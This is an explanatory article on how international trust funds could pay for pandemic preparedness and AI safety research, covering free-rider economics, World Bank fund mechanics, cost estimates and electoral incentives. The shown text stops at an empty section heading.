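# Global trust funds for pandemic preparedness, AI safety research and other long-term public goods

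## What a planetary trust fund is and why people propose one

A planetary trust fund is a pool of money that many countries pay into for a purpose meant to outlast the governments that agreed to it. Its income does not require a new vote each year. The term has no fixed legal meaning. Advocates mostly want such a fund to support pandemic preparedness (surveillance, laboratories, trained staff, research and stockpiles that countries build up before an outbreak), AI safety research (work on making AI systems behave as intended, testing them for dangers and limiting the harm they can do) and the upkeep of the oceans and atmosphere. The benefits of all three cross borders, and most arrive years after the spending.

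A trust fund is money that one party, the trustee, holds for a stated purpose or for the benefit of others. A planetary trust fund also pools money across countries, serves a long-lasting purpose, and draws on revenue outside the yearly budget vote. A fund can have any one of these features without the others.

The Pandemic Fund, which governments founded in 2022, pools money but depends on pledges from national budgets. According to the Independent Panel's *Financing Pandemic Readiness* (2025), it had $1 billion in pledges towards a $2 billion goal, including $667 million from the United States, and its viability was uncertain if the American money did not arrive. Other funds are meant to serve future generations but belong to a single country. Weiss (2024), in *Marshalling the Planetary Trust*, cites two examples from 2014: India's Supreme Court made a trust fund for future generations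 a condition of mining in the state of Goa, and Burkina Faso created a Fund for Future Generations by law. A national pollution tax can raise revenue every year without a new vote, but the money stays in the country and the treasury may spend it on anything. Stone (1992) argued in *A Proposal in Observation of Biosphere Day* that a government that comes to rely on the income from such a tax also has less reason to end the pollution.

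### Why countries underpay

The economic case rests on the idea of a global public good, a benefit that people in all countries can enjoy without using it up and that is hard to withhold from anyone. Early warning of a new virus is a fair example. Because a country can benefit without contributing, each has a reason to free ride, or let others pay.

Suppose a project costs $1 billion and gives each of ten equal countries a benefit of $300 million. The benefits total $3 billion, so the world gains $2 billion net, but a country that pays for the project alone loses $700 million. If several countries share the cost, whether each one gains or loses depends on how many contribute.

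| Countries that pay | Cost to each payer | Net result for each payer | Gain for each non-payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 million | −$700 million | $300 million |
| 3 | $333 million | −$33 million | $300 million |
| 4 | $250 million | +$50 million | $300 million |
| 10 | $100 million | +$200 million | (none left) |

If all ten countries split the cost evenly, each gains $200 million, but a country that drops out while the other nine carry on gains $300 million. Each remaining country has the same incentive to leave until only four are left. Those four have a reason to stay, because three payers would each lose money and the project would collapse. Four countries might therefore carry the whole cost while six benefit without paying. Since every country would rather be one of the six, it may take a long time for four to agree to pay.

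Delayed benefits weaken the incentive to contribute. If ministers count a benefit at only a third of its value because it comes after they leave office, $300 million becomes $100 million, and a country only breaks even under the ten-way split. Unequal size can help, because a country that stood to gain more than $1 billion by itself would pay the full cost even if the others contributed nothing.

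Ten towns in one country would solve this problem through a national tax, but no authority can tax countries. Club de Madrid, a forum of former presidents and prime ministers, points out in *Building Financing Models to Support Global Public Goods at Scale* (2026) that beyond the nation state there is no government and no "democratically validated public budget". It uses the economist William Nordhaus's term "Westphalian dilemma" for this difficulty, in which only states can create universal commitments and nobody can oblige them to do so.

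A common fund is one attempt at a substitute. It can fix each country's share in advance, and its founders can agree that nobody pays until all ten have signed. Under that rule, a country that refuses would expect to get nothing instead of $300 million, but only if it believes the other nine would abandon the fund. It has good reason to doubt that, because the nine would each still gain about $189 million by going ahead without it.

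Writers on catastrophic risk have used this reasoning for some time. *Existential Risks* (Future of Humanity Institute, 2017) applies it to disaster risk reduction in general, including engineered pandemics, and concludes that individual nations would tend to underinvest. *Financing Pandemic Preparedness and Response* (Radin and Eleftheriades, 2021) attributes the trouble with pandemics to "a failure to finance global public goods". *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025), by researchers from several institutions, considers how far the same label fits AI safety.

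During the COVID-19 pandemic, the ACT-Accelerator, an international effort to supply tests, treatments and vaccines, initially asked for $38.1 billion and received less than half, according to a Club de Madrid brief. The brief also repeats a 2003 rule of thumb that producing a range of critical global public goods would cost between 1 and 10 percent of what going without them costs. That range is wide and the estimate old, and Club de Madrid concedes that nobody can say precisely how much countries already spend. One recent OECD-based figure suggests that as much as 60 percent of bilateral aid went to global public goods in 2017–21, but it includes the cost of hosting refugees in donor countries. Norway examined its own aid more closely and arrived at about 20 percent.

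Those shares matter to the case for a separate fund because virus surveillance paid for from an aid budget leaves less money for schools and clinics in poor countries, and aid budgets are shrinking. Club de Madrid therefore wants any finance for global public goods to come on top of existing aid.

### How money moves through a fund

Many large international funds are financial intermediary funds, in which the World Bank holds the money and a separate board decides how to spend it. If a finance ministry promises such a fund $50 million for disease laboratories, it signs a contribution agreement with the Bank. The World Bank's *Financial Intermediary Funds (FIFs)* defines this agreement as a legally binding document. The agreement may split the sum into instalments or attach conditions.

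As trustee, the Bank receives, holds and invests the cash, but it has no say in what the fund supports (World Bank, 2024). The board chooses the projects, and a secretariat handles the daily work. When the board approves a grant, it commits the fund to a financial liability, and the trustee tracks how much remains for future commitments. On the board's instruction, the trustee transfers the money to an implementing body, such as a development bank or a UN agency. The implementing body passes it to the recipient, perhaps a health ministry that hires laboratory staff, and supervises the work. Arrangements vary. Since fiscal 2017, for example, most contributors to the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria have paid their cash to the fund's secretariat, which passes it to the trustee.

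A fund can have four quite different totals at once: what donors have pledged, what they have paid in, what the board has committed and what the trustee has sent out. Announcements tend to give the pledged total. The lower figures are in the trustee's accounts. For the Pandemic Fund, the World Bank (2025) reports receipts, transfers and the remaining balance to the board.

As trustee of a financial intermediary fund, the World Bank has a narrower job than a trustee in ordinary trust law. In an Anglo-American trust, as described in *We Do Not Hold the Earth in Trust* (Gaba, 2003), a settlor puts assets into the trust and writes its terms. The trustee legally owns the assets, manages them with wide discretion and must put the beneficiaries' interests first. The Bank holds a financial intermediary fund's assets, but the fund's board decides how to use them.

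The money can enter a fund in five main ways:

- Periodic pledges: donors promise the next budget at a replenishment, a fundraising round that usually comes every three years or so.
- Assessed contributions: member states owe a payment under a treaty or membership rule, on an agreed scale.
- Binding long-term pledges: governments sign a legal promise to pay over many years, and the fund may borrow against it to spend sooner, which is known as frontloading.
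- Earmarked levies: a charge on an activity, such as a flight or an oil shipment, goes to a fixed purpose.
- Endowment returns: the fund invests its capital and spends only the returns, or a set share.

Even a clear legal obligation to pay does not guarantee payment. Members of the United Nations owe assessed contributions, yet in January 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres warned of "imminent financial collapse" and cited record levels of unpaid contributions (Franczak and Abrar, 2026, *Moving from Crisis Management to Resource Mobilization in the UN80 Process*).

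### The planetary trust as a duty

The word "planetary" in this setting goes back to the American legal scholar Edith Brown Weiss, who argued in *The Planetary Trust* (1984) that humanity holds the planet's natural and cultural resources in trust for every generation. Each generation is both a trustee for later generations and a beneficiary with a right to use what it has inherited. It must preserve the diversity of the resource base and pass the planet on in no worse condition than it received it.

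This is a fiduciary duty, like the one a trustee owes a beneficiary, rather than a pot of money, and she hoped that law and political institutions would adopt it. The abstract of her 1984 article draws on the law of trusts and doesn't mention a fund. In *Climate Change, Intergenerational Equity, and International Law* (2008), a reprint of a 1987 conference paper, she calls for a global strategy and a declaration of planetary rights and obligations. Her 1989 book, as summarized in Barresi's *Beyond Fairness to Future Generations* (1997), adds commissions to hear complaints and a duty on wealthier countries to help finance the efforts of poorer ones. The closest these works come to a fund is that duty and a remark in a later chapter, the United Nations University's *Alternative approaches to intergenerational equity*, that generations could use revenue bonds to spread the cost of repairing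 environmental damage.

By 2024, forty years later, Weiss had widened the planetary trust to cover threats from biotechnology and artificial intelligence, and she named pandemics among the dangers to future generations. Her six priority strategies were a declaration, representation for future generations, research, monitoring, new institutions and education. She still did not propose a global fund, but she counted the International Monetary Fund's Resilience and Sustainability Trust as one of the positive developments in finance. That trust lends to poorer countries for long-term challenges.

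Gaba thinks the trust metaphor is misleading. A trust needs a settlor who deliberately creates it and states its terms, and nobody did that for the Earth. Without terms, people cannot use the trust to determine what the living owe. They have to settle that by moral argument first, and the trust then adds nothing. Gaba notes that he has moral obligations to his dog without holding his assets in trust for it. Ordinary trust law would even let the trustee sell or transform most of the assets, so long as the purpose of the trust allowed it.

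This seems right as a criticism of the metaphor, but it has much less force against an actual fund, where the contributors are in effect the settlors and sign written terms. It still applies in part, because a trustee has wide discretion when a trust has successive beneficiaries and its terms do not say how to divide the assets among them. A board with a mandate to serve "present and future generations" would have the same discretion to favour the present.

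Some lawyers have tried to link the duty to actual funding. The article *Conservation trust funds* presents funds for nature conservation as a way to apply Weiss's principle that the present generation should compensate later ones for the costs it imposes on them. Stone went further in 1992 and proposed a Global Commons Trust Fund with all three features of a planetary trust fund. Countries would pay for their use of the atmosphere, the high seas and space, and international agencies would spend the proceeds on maintaining them. He suggested charging 10 cents on each ton of carbon (about $700 million a year), $1 on each ton of waste that countries dump at sea (over $200 million) and a tenth of one percent of the value of the fish catch ($500 million), with smaller sums from offshore oil and gas and from other air pollutants. The fish figure implies a catch worth $500 billion, or nearly $3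 a pound, which looks too high. The other charges come to about $1 billion.

Stone deliberately kept the rates low. In 1990 Brazil's president-elect, Fernando Collor, had proposed a UN-managed carbon tax of $100 a ton, which he estimated would raise $450 billion a year. Stone doubted that countries would agree to it, or that they should give the UN control of so much money. He also distinguished his plan from Rajiv Gandhi's Planet Protection Fund, a tax on rich countries' national product to benefit poorer ones, because his own levies would be based on use of the commons, not wealth.

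### Funds and proposals to date

As of December 2026, no intergovernmental fund appears to cover both pandemic preparedness and AI safety research. A private one comes near. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* names engineered pandemics and advanced AI among its concerns, but it runs on philanthropic donations, and the three grants it lists for October 2026 range from $70,000 to $100,000. The main steps so far are these:

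- 1984: Weiss proposes the planetary trust, a duty with no fund attached.
- 1990: The parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against ozone-depleting chemicals, agree on a fund that richer members finance through assessed contributions.
- 1992: Stone proposes the Global Commons Trust Fund. Governments never create it.
- 2002: The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria begins work.
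- March 2020: Four American organisations propose a Global Health Security Challenge Fund, which would offer countries loans and grants for preparedness, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Preventing the Next Pandemic* explains.
- 2021: The Independent Panel calls in May for an International Pandemic Financing Facility, and a second panel, which the G20 commissioned, follows with its own call for a fund. The Center for Global Development traces both back to the 2020 proposal.
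- 2022: Governments establish the Pandemic Fund. Two years later its co-chairs, Basri and Nsanzimana (2024), in *Two years ago world leaders established a global pandemic fund*, call for new and sustained investment in preparedness.
- September 2024: A UN advisory body recommends a global fund for AI. The follow-up report, the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), concerns help for countries that lack computing power, data and skills, which is a different purpose from AI safety research.
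- November 2025: The National Academy of Medicine's *Closing the Deal* (2025) recommends drawing more private capital into pandemic preparedness, through insurance and advance commitments, and making more use of the International Monetary Fund's existing trusts.

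## Which goods a global fund should pay for

Advocates attach the label "global public good" to a great many things, and a fund that paid for all of them would soon be building hospitals. Four questions narrow the field:

- Is the good open to all, so that one country's use leaves just as much for the others?
- Does the benefit cross borders?
- Do states, left to themselves, provide too little of it?
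- Is money what is missing?

A project can fail on any one of these. Radin and Eleftheriades exclude hospitals and midwife training from their proposed pandemic facility because most of the benefit stays in the country that provides them. The knowledge of how to make polio vaccines has helped people everywhere, but no international fund had to pay for the research because the March of Dimes, an American charity, funded it to benefit Americans. The economist Scott Barrett recounts this in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006).

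In Barrett's account of SARS, a deadly respiratory disease, the Chinese authorities kept the outbreak secret, and within weeks the disease had spread around the world. International rules at the time required countries to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever. Money for extra laboratories would have done little to help, because the authorities had chosen not to disclose the outbreak.

### Sum, weakest link and best shot

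Suppose three countries put 2, 5 and 9 units of effort into protecting the world from some danger. Everyone's safety depends on how these efforts combine. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) sets out three rules: the world's protection may equal the sum of all efforts (16), the smallest effort (2, the weakest link) or the largest (9, the best shot).

| Rule | Protection now | If the lowest contributor adds one unit | If the highest contributor adds one unit |
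|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 16 | 17 | 17 |
| Weakest link | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Best shot | 9 | 9 | 10 |

When countries' efforts add up, as cuts in greenhouse gases do, a fund should buy wherever an extra unit costs least. Under the weakest-link rule, where the result depends on the country that does least, money helps only if it goes to that country. Under the best-shot rule, where the result depends on the most successful effort, the money should go to the strongest team, and splitting it evenly among all countries would waste most of it.

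Countries also have a stronger incentive to free ride under some rules than others. Hirshleifer showed that underprovision should be milder than usual for weakest-link goods and worse for best-shot ones. A player who contributes less under the weakest-link rule lowers the result for himself as well, whereas under the best-shot rule each player can wait for somebody else to contribute. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had people contribute in sequence and found strong support for these predictions.

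Outside money has worked best where countries were willing to contribute but could not afford their share. Smallpox was a pure weakest-link problem, since the virus had to disappear from every country at once. Barrett reports that eradication saved the world about $1.35 billion a year, worth $45 billion in total at a 3 percent discount rate, against $98 million in international assistance. He gives the ratio of benefit to cost as 459 to 1, counting only the outside money. The poor countries where smallpox persisted bore two-thirds of the cost of eliminating it within their borders, and including their share lowers the ratio to roughly 150 to 1.

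Even so, the campaign nearly failed for lack of funds. About a third of the outside money came from assessed contributions to the World Health Organization (WHO). The rest came from bilateral aid and gifts, and Barrett calls the gifts "miserly". The United States alone stood to save $150 million a year, or about $5 billion on the same discounting, so it could have paid the entire bill and still saved far more than it spent.

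A pooled fund makes sense for a project that is worth its cost to the world but not to any single country. A country that gains more than the full cost of a project has reason to pay for it alone, and Barrett gives the polio vaccines as an example. Vaccines for tropical diseases present a related problem, because the countries that would gain are poor and the rich ones that could pay gain little. Barrett quotes an estimate that in 2000 only 10 percent of research money went to the 90 percent of the disease burden that falls on the world's poorest people.

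### Pandemic preparedness, item by item

Surveillance does well on the first three questions. It is mostly a weakest-link good, because a virus that circulates unnoticed in one country can reach all the others. The money should therefore go where detection is poorest. Radin and Eleftheriades estimate that aid dedicated to pandemic preparedness was only $374 million worldwide in 2019.

Grants to health ministries will not fill every gap. According to *Closing the Deal*, the 2025 report of the G20's High Level Independent Panel, 210 million people lived in areas that armed groups controlled or contested in 2024. The report recommends direct grants to civil society organisations where governments lack access. It also recommends some kind of fund to offset the economic losses a country suffers when it reports an outbreak quickly. This would reduce the financial incentive to hide outbreaks, although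 compensation can't do much about political embarrassment.

The two international panels that reported on pandemic finance in 2021 differed on how much pooled money should go to surveillance, according to a function-by-function comparison by Sawatzky, Onarheim and Røttingen (2021), *Financing collective global functions for pandemic preparedness and response following COVID-19*. The panel that the G20 commissioned, on which Røttingen sat, treated global surveillance as a core use of a new fund, while the WHO-commissioned panel put more weight on other kinds of preparedness. Both wanted the WHO to lead the work. They also agreed that the WHO needs higher membership dues, about two and a half times the existing level, to set health standards. These standards are also open to all and pass all four questions, but higher dues could pay for them without a new fund.

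Vaccine research is the clearest best-shot case. Knowledge of how to make a vaccine is not used up when people use it, and one success serves everybody. A fund should back the few strongest teams, perhaps several in parallel because nobody knows in advance which approach will work. Patents can later stop others from using this knowledge, which would then no longer be a public good, so the grant contract has to settle who may use the results and at what price.

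National laboratories are harder to classify. A laboratory that can identify a new virus protects the world, but on most days it tests local patients for ordinary illnesses. The fairest solution is probably for the fund to pay only the extra cost of meeting international standards. If a country would spend $7 million on a laboratory for its own needs and one that meets international standards costs $10 million, the fund would pay $3 million. The Montreal Protocol's parties adopted this principle in 1990, when they agreed to cover developing countries' "agreed incremental costs". The principle is hard to apply because a health ministry has an incentive to claim that it would have spent nothing.

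Stockpiles fail the first question because a mask or dose that one country uses is gone for the others. Countries also have reason to build stockpiles without any help. Barrett argues that because preventing bioterrorism mostly benefits foreigners, each country will tend to spend too little on it and more on limiting the damage at home, for example by storing vaccine. A shared reserve is different if its managers send supplies to wherever an outbreak begins. The doses still run out, but stopping the outbreak protects everyone. Such a reserve needs an agreed rule for who gets supplies first, and countries have to follow it even when several of them want the same supplies.

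### AI safety research, item by item

AI safety research is harder to classify with the same questions. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* distinguishes the inputs to this research from its results. Computing power, money and skilled people are scarce, and whoever holds them can keep others out, but the knowledge they produce often has the character of a public good. The paper applies all three rules to AI. Fundamental technical advances are best-shot goods, common safety standards require effort from many countries, and preventing unsafe development is a weakest-link problem because a failure anywhere can endanger everyone.

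Published methods, such as a technique for checking what a model is computing internally, pass the first two questions. States and companies probably pay for too few of them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives two reasons: exploratory safety research has large upfront costs, and much of its value goes to people who did not pay for it. Both are standard reasons for public research grants. As with vaccines, the best-shot rule favours concentrating the money on several strong groups with different ideas.

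Shared evaluations test, for instance, whether an AI model could help someone attack a power grid. The software and methods can be public, but the exact questions sometimes have to stay private, because a developer could train a model on them and the test would then measure very little. A fund could keep a private set of questions and publish the results. It could also pay independent evaluators, but they need access to models before release, which they can get only if developers agree or the law requires it.

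Risk science is perhaps the strongest candidate for global funding. It studies how likely different failures are, what incidents have occurred and how well safeguards work. A company has little reason to pay for a neutral account of the dangers of its own products, and a government may fund research only on the risks that worry its own security services. The findings are useful in every country, and contributors with different experience improve them.

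Safety work that stays inside a company fails the first question because other developers can't use it. The company gets a more reliable product from the work, so a grant might only replace money it would have spent anyway. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* adds that calling AI safety a global public good can spread responsibility so widely that leading developers feel less of it.

Even so, companies underinvest in robustness. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) explains that robustness benefits many people, while the costs fall on whoever must slow development, limit a product's release or keep emergency capacity on standby. A research grant doesn't cover those costs. Compensating a leading developer for months of delay would take far more money than any fund governments have proposed, and it would reward the firm for not having taken care already.

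The weakest link in disease control, as with smallpox, is usually a poor country that wants to do more, whereas in AI it may be a rich company in a hurry. Funding the weakest link would then mean giving public money to the least careful developer, so regulation or legal liability would be a better response. Poorer countries that want to oversee the AI systems used on their territory do need money, but much of that falls under AI capacity-building.

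Some research makes AI systems both safer and more capable. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* lists work that can be separated from capabilities, including incident procedures, harmful-content monitoring, shutdown mechanisms and test protocols. It treats technical alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, as work that can also make systems more capable, along with reliability improvements and some methods for supervising advanced models. Companies already have a reason to pay for much of this second group, because more reliable models sell better, and publishing the research may speed up an AI race. The paper also warns of "safety-washing", in which developers describe ordinary progress in capabilities as safety work.

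Refusing everything on the second list would exclude research aimed at the central problem. It seems better for a fund to ask whether a company would have done each project anyway, and whether releasing the results would help defenders more than it would help a careless developer. Reviewers will often disagree about the answers.

Money may not be what AI safety lacks. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a choice between giving computing power to safety research and slowing the research that makes AI more capable. If much safety progress happens without dedicated computing power, adding more helps relatively little, and a slowdown helps more by giving that progress time. The model does not establish which situation the world is in, but it implies that a large budget could be a poor substitute for a few extra months for safety research.

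### When a developer ignores the method

A published safety method protects people only if developers use it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes companies that may sincerely want to put safety first but face shareholder pressure to cut corners, and governments that could sign a safety agreement while secretly continuing development in classified programmes. This is already a problem, since existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. A global fund therefore needs a reason to pay for new methods if developers aren't using the ones they have.

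One reply is that knowledge and its use are separate goods that need separate remedies. Research produced the polio vaccines, and the difficulty of then getting them to children did not make that research a waste. Regulators cannot require a safety test that does not exist, and insurers cannot offer a discount for passing it. A cheaper method will also persuade some developers who rejected an expensive one. Barrett notes that once enough countries have adopted certain technologies, the rest find it in their own interest to follow, without enforcement. A common safety standard that large customers insist on might spread this way.

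Partial adoption can also be worth more than the weakest-link comparison suggests. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 1 percent chance a year of causing a disaster, and a new method cuts that to 0.1 percent. If nine adopt it, the chance of at least one disaster falls from almost 10 percent to about 2 percent. The weakest-link objection is stronger when the developer who refuses is also the most dangerous. If that firm alone has a 10 percent chance, adoption by the other nine reduces the overall risk only from 18 percent to 11 percent. Research grants can't solve that problem, but they are still worth making because they give the other developers safer methods and lawmakers something specific to require.

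### How much preparedness would cost

There are three main official estimates for pandemics and no comparable one for AI safety. Radin and Eleftheriades wrote the first for the WHO-commissioned panel in May 2021. The G20 High Level Independent Panel published *A Global Deal for Our Pandemic Age* a month later, in which it saw "every likelihood" of another pandemic within a decade. The G20 panel reconvened for *Closing the Deal* in 2025.

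| Estimate | International money per year | Other sums | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radin and Eleftheriades, 2021 | $5–10 billion | $50–100 billion available in an emergency | Earlier cost estimates and what seemed politically possible |
| G20 High Level Independent Panel, 2021 | $15 billion | More public health spending in poorer countries | Gaps in surveillance, health systems, medical supplies and governance |
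| G20 High Level Independent Panel, 2025 | At least $15 billion | 0.1–0.2% of GDP in each country; 0.5–1% of defence and security budgets in richer ones | The 2021 figure and past spending |

Radin and Eleftheriades acknowledge that their numbers are rough. They drew on earlier annual estimates ranging from $1.9 billion to $40 billion. The highest included work to prevent outbreaks from starting, which they left out. They then considered what donors might accept. The emergency figure is ten years of contributions added together, because the facility would borrow against future pledges. It is based on how much the facility could raise rather than on the cost of containing an outbreak.

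Of the G20 panel's $15 billion, $10 billion was to go to a new Global Health Threats Fund and $5 billion to the WHO and the development banks, Sight Magazine reported. Poorer countries would also raise their public spending on health by about 1 percent of GDP over five years. The National Academy of Medicine's *G20 High Level Independent Panel Releases Report on Financing the Global Commons* gives a total of at least $75 billion over the first five years, which it says would at least double existing spending. The panel kept the $15 billion unchanged in 2025 despite four years of inflation. Part of it must now also cover emergency purchases, and the panel concedes that too little work has been done to estimate their cost.

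The domestic benchmark of 0.1 to 0.2 percent of GDP comes to $110–220 billion a year worldwide, including the $15 billion. It rests on a study by the WHO, the World Bank and the OECD, which estimated that the world spent $113 billion on preparedness and response in 2016 and $267 billion in 2021. The panel reasoned that a little over $100 billion a year had left the world unprepared for COVID-19, so countries needed at least that much and probably more. This inference is sensible, but it is based on past spending rather than an estimate of what preparedness would cost. The bottom of the range is about the same as the amount that the panel says left the world unprepared.

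A benchmark set as a share of GDP also provides the least money per person in the countries where detection is weakest. In a country with an average income of $1,000, 0.2 percent of GDP is $2 per person. Low-income countries spent about $3.50 per person in 2022, compared with $122 in high-income countries, and outside sources paid 78 percent of the $3.50. If outside aid disappeared, a poor country could meet the benchmark and still spend less than before. This possible shortfall is a better argument for pooled money than the global total is.

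The sums look small compared with the expected damage. *Closing the Deal* cites an estimate that pandemics will cost the world over $700 billion a year on average. Spending $15 billion would pay for itself if it reduced those losses by little more than 2 percent. Nobody has shown that it would, but the required reduction is small.

### A case that counts only people alive today

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make a broader calculation that includes AI. Some philosophers argue that governments should prevent human extinction mainly for the sake of the vast number of people who might otherwise live in the future. Shulman and Thornley think that this argument proves too much, since it would justify extreme sacrifices now for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject them. They use the ordinary cost-benefit method that American agencies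 apply to road safety. The calculation concerns nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that kill at least five billion people, and it goes as follows:

1. Published estimates put the risk over a century at 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war. Together they come to about 17 percent, or 1.85 percent per decade.
2. A ten-year package of American measures would cost less than $400 billion and reduce the risk in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
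3. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five of every nine people. The reduction therefore saves about 181,500 American lives on average.
4. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure that the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. Discounted at 7 percent a year for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion. About 80 percent of it, or $517 billion, goes to Americans alive today.

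The weakest input is the estimate that the package would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a thousand worlds like ours and judging that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. They consider this estimate conservative and think 0.5 points is a better one, but no trial or historical record supports either number. The package breaks even at about 0.06 points, so the conservative version of the case fails if the true reduction is less than about 60% of the estimate.

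The benefit depends only on the size of the reduction, so the 1.85 percent baseline matters less than it seems. The baseline does show how ambitious the reduction is. The package has to remove 0.1 percentage points, which is about a twentieth of the risk with the AI estimate included, but would be about an eighth if AI posed no such danger.

The result also depends on the value placed on a life. Some health analysts judge treatments by the cost of an extra year of healthy life. At $100,000 a year, the benefit is $412 billion, which barely covers the cost of the package. At the older, often-cited threshold of $50,000, the benefit would be about half the cost. Shulman and Thornley consider that threshold outdated and arbitrary, and they believe many of the individual measures would be worth funding even if it were used. Their discounting is conservative, however, since it assumes that the government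 pays everything at the start and sees no benefit for ten years. With a 3 percent discount rate, the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and the 0.5-point reduction, benefits exceed costs twentyfold.

Almost all the money in the package is for biological threats. The itemised costs total $320 billion, of which AI safety and governance get at most $10 billion. On the same conservative assumptions, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it had about a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. The calculation does not identify which AI projects would achieve this, so it can't replace the item-by-item test.

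The argument for spending on pandemic preparedness that depends least on guesswork does not require forecasting unprecedented disasters. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and a pandemic of that severity has struck about once a century. Reducing a 1 percent annual risk by a fifth is therefore worth $32 billion a year. The pandemic measures in the package cost about $30 billion a year, so their benefits would narrowly exceed their cost if they achieved that reduction. The once-a-century rate may well be too low, since the Center for Global Development sees a significant risk of another pandemic at least as damaging within fifteen years.

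Shulman and Thornley's case is about one large country acting for itself, so it does not yet show that a global fund should do the spending. On the same assumptions, a country of 10 million people would gain only about $20 billion from the $400 billion package and could not justify paying for it alone. A coalition could also justify larger projects, such as a $1 trillion measure that achieved the same reduction in risk, which would be too expensive for the United States alone. But on these figures the United States already has reason to buy the $400 billion package without help, just as it had reason to pay for the whole smallpox campaign, so free riding cannot be the only thing that holds its spending down.

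## The argument that separate money escapes the electoral cycle

Advocates of separate funds usually attribute low spending on preparedness to the electoral calendar as well as to free riding. A minister who funds disease surveillance this year takes the money from something voters can see, and the outbreak that surveillance prevents might have come long after the minister left office. Day (2024) argues in *The Summit of the Future is a Chance to 'Human Proof'* that people generally favour the present and that democracies tend to be the worst cases, because election dates and public opinion directly affect political decisions.

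The argument for a separate fund has four premises, and the last follows from the other three:

1. Preparedness pays off after the next election.
2. Office-holders therefore spend too little on it.
3. Revenue that needs no yearly vote is harder to cut.
4. So a separate fund with such revenue provides for preparedness more steadily than national budgets do.

Radin and Eleftheriades also argue for long-term, reliable finance, because laboratories and surveillance systems have running costs every year. Their example is the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development and received two ten-year commitments from Norway. They credit these commitments with letting CEPI invest steadily in new technologies, including vaccines for COVID-19. The example supports steady funding, but it also shows that an elected government can make ten-year commitments.

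The first premise is true of severe pandemics. If one occurs about once a century, a programme against it has roughly a 4 percent chance of showing a benefit within a four-year term. Floods and storms are more frequent, so protection against them can show a benefit much sooner.

### What voters reward

William Nordhaus's *The Political Business Cycle* (1975) sets out the classic model of electoral timing. Voters in the model judge a government by its record on unemployment and inflation, but gradually forget older figures. Stimulus lowers unemployment before it raises prices, so a government that wants votes stimulates the economy before an election and tightens policy afterwards. Nordhaus compared this prediction with unemployment in nine countries and found a marked pattern in only three: the United States, West Germany and New Zealand. The model is about the timing of stimulus, so it supports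 the second premise only by analogy.

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) provides more direct evidence. It compares federal disaster spending in some 3,000 American counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The method controls for lasting differences between counties and for the national mood in each election, so it tests whether the president's party did better where disaster spending had risen more than elsewhere.

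Voters rewarded the incumbent party for spending on disaster relief. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county increased the party's vote share there by about 0.77 percentage points, or one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no measurable effect on votes. Between 1985 and 2004, the US federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

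Yet preparedness was better value. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on it prevented about $7 of damage in a single four-year cycle and about $15 in the long run. The long-run estimate is very uncertain, with a standard error that implies a range of roughly $3 to $27, but even at the low end the spending would have saved more than it cost. They also caution that the figure is an average for past projects and that an additional project could save less.

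The details of this evidence point to a different cause, though it looks like strong support for the first two premises. Healy and Malhotra found that preparedness projects which began and ended within one presidential term also won no votes. Relief in the final year before an election had about the same effect as relief over three years, which they would not expect if voters were simply short-sighted. Who received the money did matter. Relief won votes when it was paid directly to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops, but not when it was spent on shared needs, such as clearing debris.

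Voters may therefore be overlooking public goods in general, even those that bring benefits quickly. Research on health spending fits this reading. In *Health Care as Social Investment?*, Jacques, Baute and colleagues (2026) found that people in four OECD countries who were in poor health or dissatisfied with their health services gave priority to treatment over prevention. A global fund would buy shared goods almost exclusively, so voters might overlook its work even if every project produced benefits before the next election.

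Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute that voters undervalue prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023 about both natural and public health disasters. In 2021, 69 percent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20 percent wanted the opposite. The researchers also described to respondents governors seeking re-election who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on prevention or relief. Extra spending on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as extra spending on relief.

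Between 1990 and 2022, American voters approved 82 percent of the referendums on disaster prevention that state legislatures put to them at general elections, compared with 75 percent of such referendums on all subjects over a similar period. But there were only 11 prevention measures, and some followed a recent disaster, when supporters could expect voters to be sympathetic. The surveys also used online volunteers rather than a random sample.

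Both studies can be right, because they measure different things. Gilens and colleagues told people what the governor had spent, and a referendum puts the project on the ballot paper. In an ordinary election, few voters know that an agency has strengthened a flood wall. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief. Politicians who believe this have little reason to publicise prevention, so voters don't hear about it and can't reward it. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) summarises an earlier study that also attributes the problem to a lack of information, rather than a lack of experience with disasters.

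A weaker version of the second premise holds. Office-holders currently gain few votes from preparedness, but they might gain more if voters knew about it.

### What governments spend

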